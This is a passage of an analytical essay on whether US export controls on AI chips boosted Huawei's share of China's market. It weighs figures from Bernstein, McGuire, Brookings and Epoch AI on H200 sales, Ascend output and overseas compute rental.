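It might have had to charge less for them, though. The price of Huawei's 950PR rose by about 20% on strong demand. If Nvidia's absence caused the whole increase, and Huawei raised the price of every chip by as much, the effect on its expected 2026 revenue of about $12 billion would be:

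$12 billion − ($12 billion ÷ 1.2) = $2 billion

That is a useful amount of money, but Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, and the export controls limit how much it can buy, whatever the price.

A protected market could matter more later. Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT take less risk in building factories if they know Nvidia will not be competing when the factories open. If Bernstein is right that Chinese output will catch up with demand in 2028, Huawei would start to lose sales to Nvidia around then without protection, so protection would be worth much more than $2 billion a year. This step of the argument is therefore weak for 2025 and 2026 but more plausible for the end of the decade.

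### Will developers stay with Huawei?

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted by Brookings, thinks large purchases of the H200 "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives". If he is right, keeping the H200 out of China gives Chinese cloud companies more reason to adapt their software to local chips. DeepSeek has already done some of this work for its V4 model.

But DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training. A company that uses both kinds of chip keeps engineers who know Nvidia's software, so it can return to Nvidia fairly easily. The $35 billion of orders suggests that several companies would do so.

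Nvidia also benefits from the difficulty of switching to Huawei. Developers have moved only part of the work of running models to Huawei, and it took official pressure and a severe shortage to make them do so. They may well stay with Huawei in the 2030s if its software becomes as good as Nvidia's and Beijing keeps up the pressure, but there is little evidence so far that they would stay by choice.

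### Is this 5G again?

Huang told the House committees that the United States must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G". According to Brookings, American officials feared in 2019 that Huawei's good, cheap equipment would form the backbone of 5G phone networks around the world, so they cut the company off from American technology. Huawei responded by developing its own chips, and in September 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

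The phone is good evidence that controls can push Huawei into developing substitutes. However, Huawei had plenty of 5G equipment to export, whereas it has put the overseas launch of its AI chips on hold because it can't meet demand in China. Foreign customers therefore can't build data centres with them.

Huang's principles also give some support to the other side. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but also that America should be able to get more of the most advanced chips than any other country. Under the second principle, how much computing power each country has matters more than who supplies it.

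### The argument that the controls are working

McGuire says the October 2022 controls were meant to limit China's computing power and so hinder its ability to develop or run AI models at scale, not to protect Nvidia's sales. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likewise said in July 2026 that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China", according to EconoTimes. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

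Bernstein's July 2025 model shows how a high Chinese share can be compatible with this aim. In that model, Chinese suppliers had $16.1 billion of a $37 billion market, or 44%. Removing all of Nvidia's sales would leave a market of $17.1 billion, of which Chinese suppliers would have 94%. Their share would more than double even though they made no more chips, and Chinese buyers would receive less than half as much hardware by value.

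McGuire has some direct evidence that the shortage hurts. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper in December 2025. American cloud companies were also spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, a gap that McGuire attributes mainly to China's lack of chips.

The spending gap is the weaker evidence, because Chinese companies may also have less to gain from building data centres. Brookings cites estimates that using Chinese models costs about a sixth as much per token as using leading American ones. Lower prices mean less revenue to pay for data centres, even when chips are available.

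Brookings accepts that the controls have left Chinese models months behind American ones. It doubts that this matters much, because it thinks China will benefit more from spreading good, cheap models through its economy than from having the best model. Brookings and McGuire therefore disagree about the value of being ahead in AI, and chip sales figures can't show who is right.

### Three million H200s

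In his best-known calculation, McGuire estimated that loosening the controls to let China buy three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

He assumed high Chinese production to avoid exaggerating the effect of the sales. The totals below come from multiplying his chip numbers by each chip's TPP, the performance score in the US export rules.

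| McGuire's assumptions | Chips | Combined TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H200s sold to China in 2026 | 3 million | 47.5 billion |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 1 million 910Cs and 1 million 950s | 20.0 billion |
| Huawei's output in 2027 | 4 million 950s | 32.0 billion |

The H200s alone would provide about one and a half times as much computing power as everything Huawei would make in 2027. Adding Huawei's 2026 output brings China's 2026 total to 67.5 billion. To match that in a single year, Huawei would need about 4.2 million Ascend 960s, assuming each is twice as powerful as a 950. At the time, Huawei planned to launch the 960 at the end of 2027, which explains why McGuire's answer was 2028 or 2029.

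Huawei has since moved the first Ascend 960 up to early 2027, so the date could be earlier if Huawei could make millions of them. But under Epoch AI's baseline forecast, three million H200s would be equivalent to about three years of Huawei's output at its 2028 rate.

McGuire also wrote that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance each received 750,000 of the chips and each put its whole share in one data centre, each of those centres would be nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis. This shows the scale of the sales he had in mind, but few companies would put all their new chips on one site.

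The most doubtful assumption is the number of H200s. At $30,000 each, three million would cost $90 billion, but Bernstein estimated total Chinese demand for AI chips at only $37 billion for 2025 and $69 billion for 2027. Three million H200s would provide about 9% of the computing power McGuire expected Nvidia to produce in 2026. Nvidia could perhaps have supplied that many, but it is much less clear that Chinese companies could have paid for them.

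Nvidia's actual licensed sales in the quarter to October imply roughly 80,000 chips, less than 3% of McGuire's number.

Even so, his basic point holds at a more realistic scale. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would calculate as fast as two thirds of the Ascends that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. By keeping them out of the mainland, Beijing limited China's computing power much as McGuire wanted US export policy to.

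### How much would Huawei have gained anyway?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chip exports. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 industrial plan the following year. Huawei was also designing AI chips before the controls. TSMC made an early one, the Ascend 910A, until the US government cut off Huawei's access in 2020.

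For years, though, this policy alone did little to move private buyers away from Nvidia. Kok and colleagues write that Chinese companies once treated home-grown chips as a backup. Huang says Nvidia had 95% of the market before the controls.

Bernstein's older projections give a rough idea of what the latest restrictions added. Before the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, the firm expected Chinese suppliers to meet 37% of China's demand that year. Its later estimate gave them 58% of sales, of which Huawei had 40 percentage points, or about 69% of the Chinese total. If Huawei had made up the same proportion of the earlier 37%, its share would have been:

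37% × 0.69 = about 26%

By this calculation, which is not Bernstein's, a little over a third of Huawei's 40% share came from the collapse in Nvidia's sales after April 2025. The US and Chinese governments both caused that collapse, so US export controls account for only part of its effect on Huawei's share.

Huawei probably gained much less in sales than in market share. In July 2025, Bernstein thought the H20 ban had added only about 10% to Chinese suppliers' sales, and its later estimate shows no clear gain over its original projection.

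This comparison starts in 2025, when Nvidia could already sell only weakened chips in China. If Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips there since 2022, Huawei's share would probably have been well below 26%.

But the United States also restricted how Huawei could make its chips, which made it harder for Huawei to compete. Without those controls, Huawei could have kept buying TSMC's processors and bought as much South Korean memory as it could afford. It wanted TSMC's processors enough to obtain them in violation of the controls. With legal access to the same suppliers as Nvidia, Huawei might have won a large share of the market by making better chips.

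People arguing over "the controls" often mix up these two policies. Restricting Nvidia's sales helps Huawei win customers, while restricting manufacturing limits what Huawei can sell them. Someone could accept Huang's argument for selling Nvidia chips and still support the limits on chipmaking tools and memory. Huawei's market share reflects both policies, so it cannot show the effect of either one on its own.

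The controls probably increased Huawei's sales most among internet companies. State-owned telecoms operators and local governments would have bought many Huawei chips anyway, because Beijing can direct their spending. Alibaba and ByteDance had less reason to buy from Huawei, a competitor of theirs, until Nvidia became an unreliable supplier.

Analysts who spoke to the Associated Press described the result without separating these causes. Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies confirmed only that Nvidia had lost ground to Huawei. He Hui, director of semiconductor research at the advisory firm Omdia, said that "China now believes in its own self-sufficiency and supply capabilities", according to ABC News. The word "now" suggests that this confidence is recent, which slightly favours the view that the controls changed Chinese thinking. But confidence doesn't show that China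 has enough capacity, and Rui Ma, founder of Tech Buzz China, said in the same story that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

### What market share leaves out

A count of sales in China doesn't include the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this overseas capacity would equal about one million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The 2026 projection is higher than Epoch's estimate of Huawei's total AI chip production that year.

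The projection came before Washington's November 2026 rule against renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. After the announcement, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access could delay a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centre expansion.

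These statements are better evidence about AI progress than any market share, because they come from companies describing their own plans. They are still only early warnings, since delays to models will take months to appear and Chinese developers may make up for some of the lost computing power with more efficient methods. The statements also suggest that the earlier controls had limited effect on companies able to rent abroad, because a new restriction would have caused those companies less trouble if the earlier ones had already constrained them.

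Bernstein's market shares don't measure how much hardware Chinese developers obtained. If every supplier had sold twice as many chips in China in 2025 at the same prices, Huawei and Nvidia would still have had 40% each, but Chinese developers would have had twice as much new hardware. The shares also don't show how many of Huawei's customers would have bought from Nvidia under a different policy, or how much sooner those customers' models would have improved.
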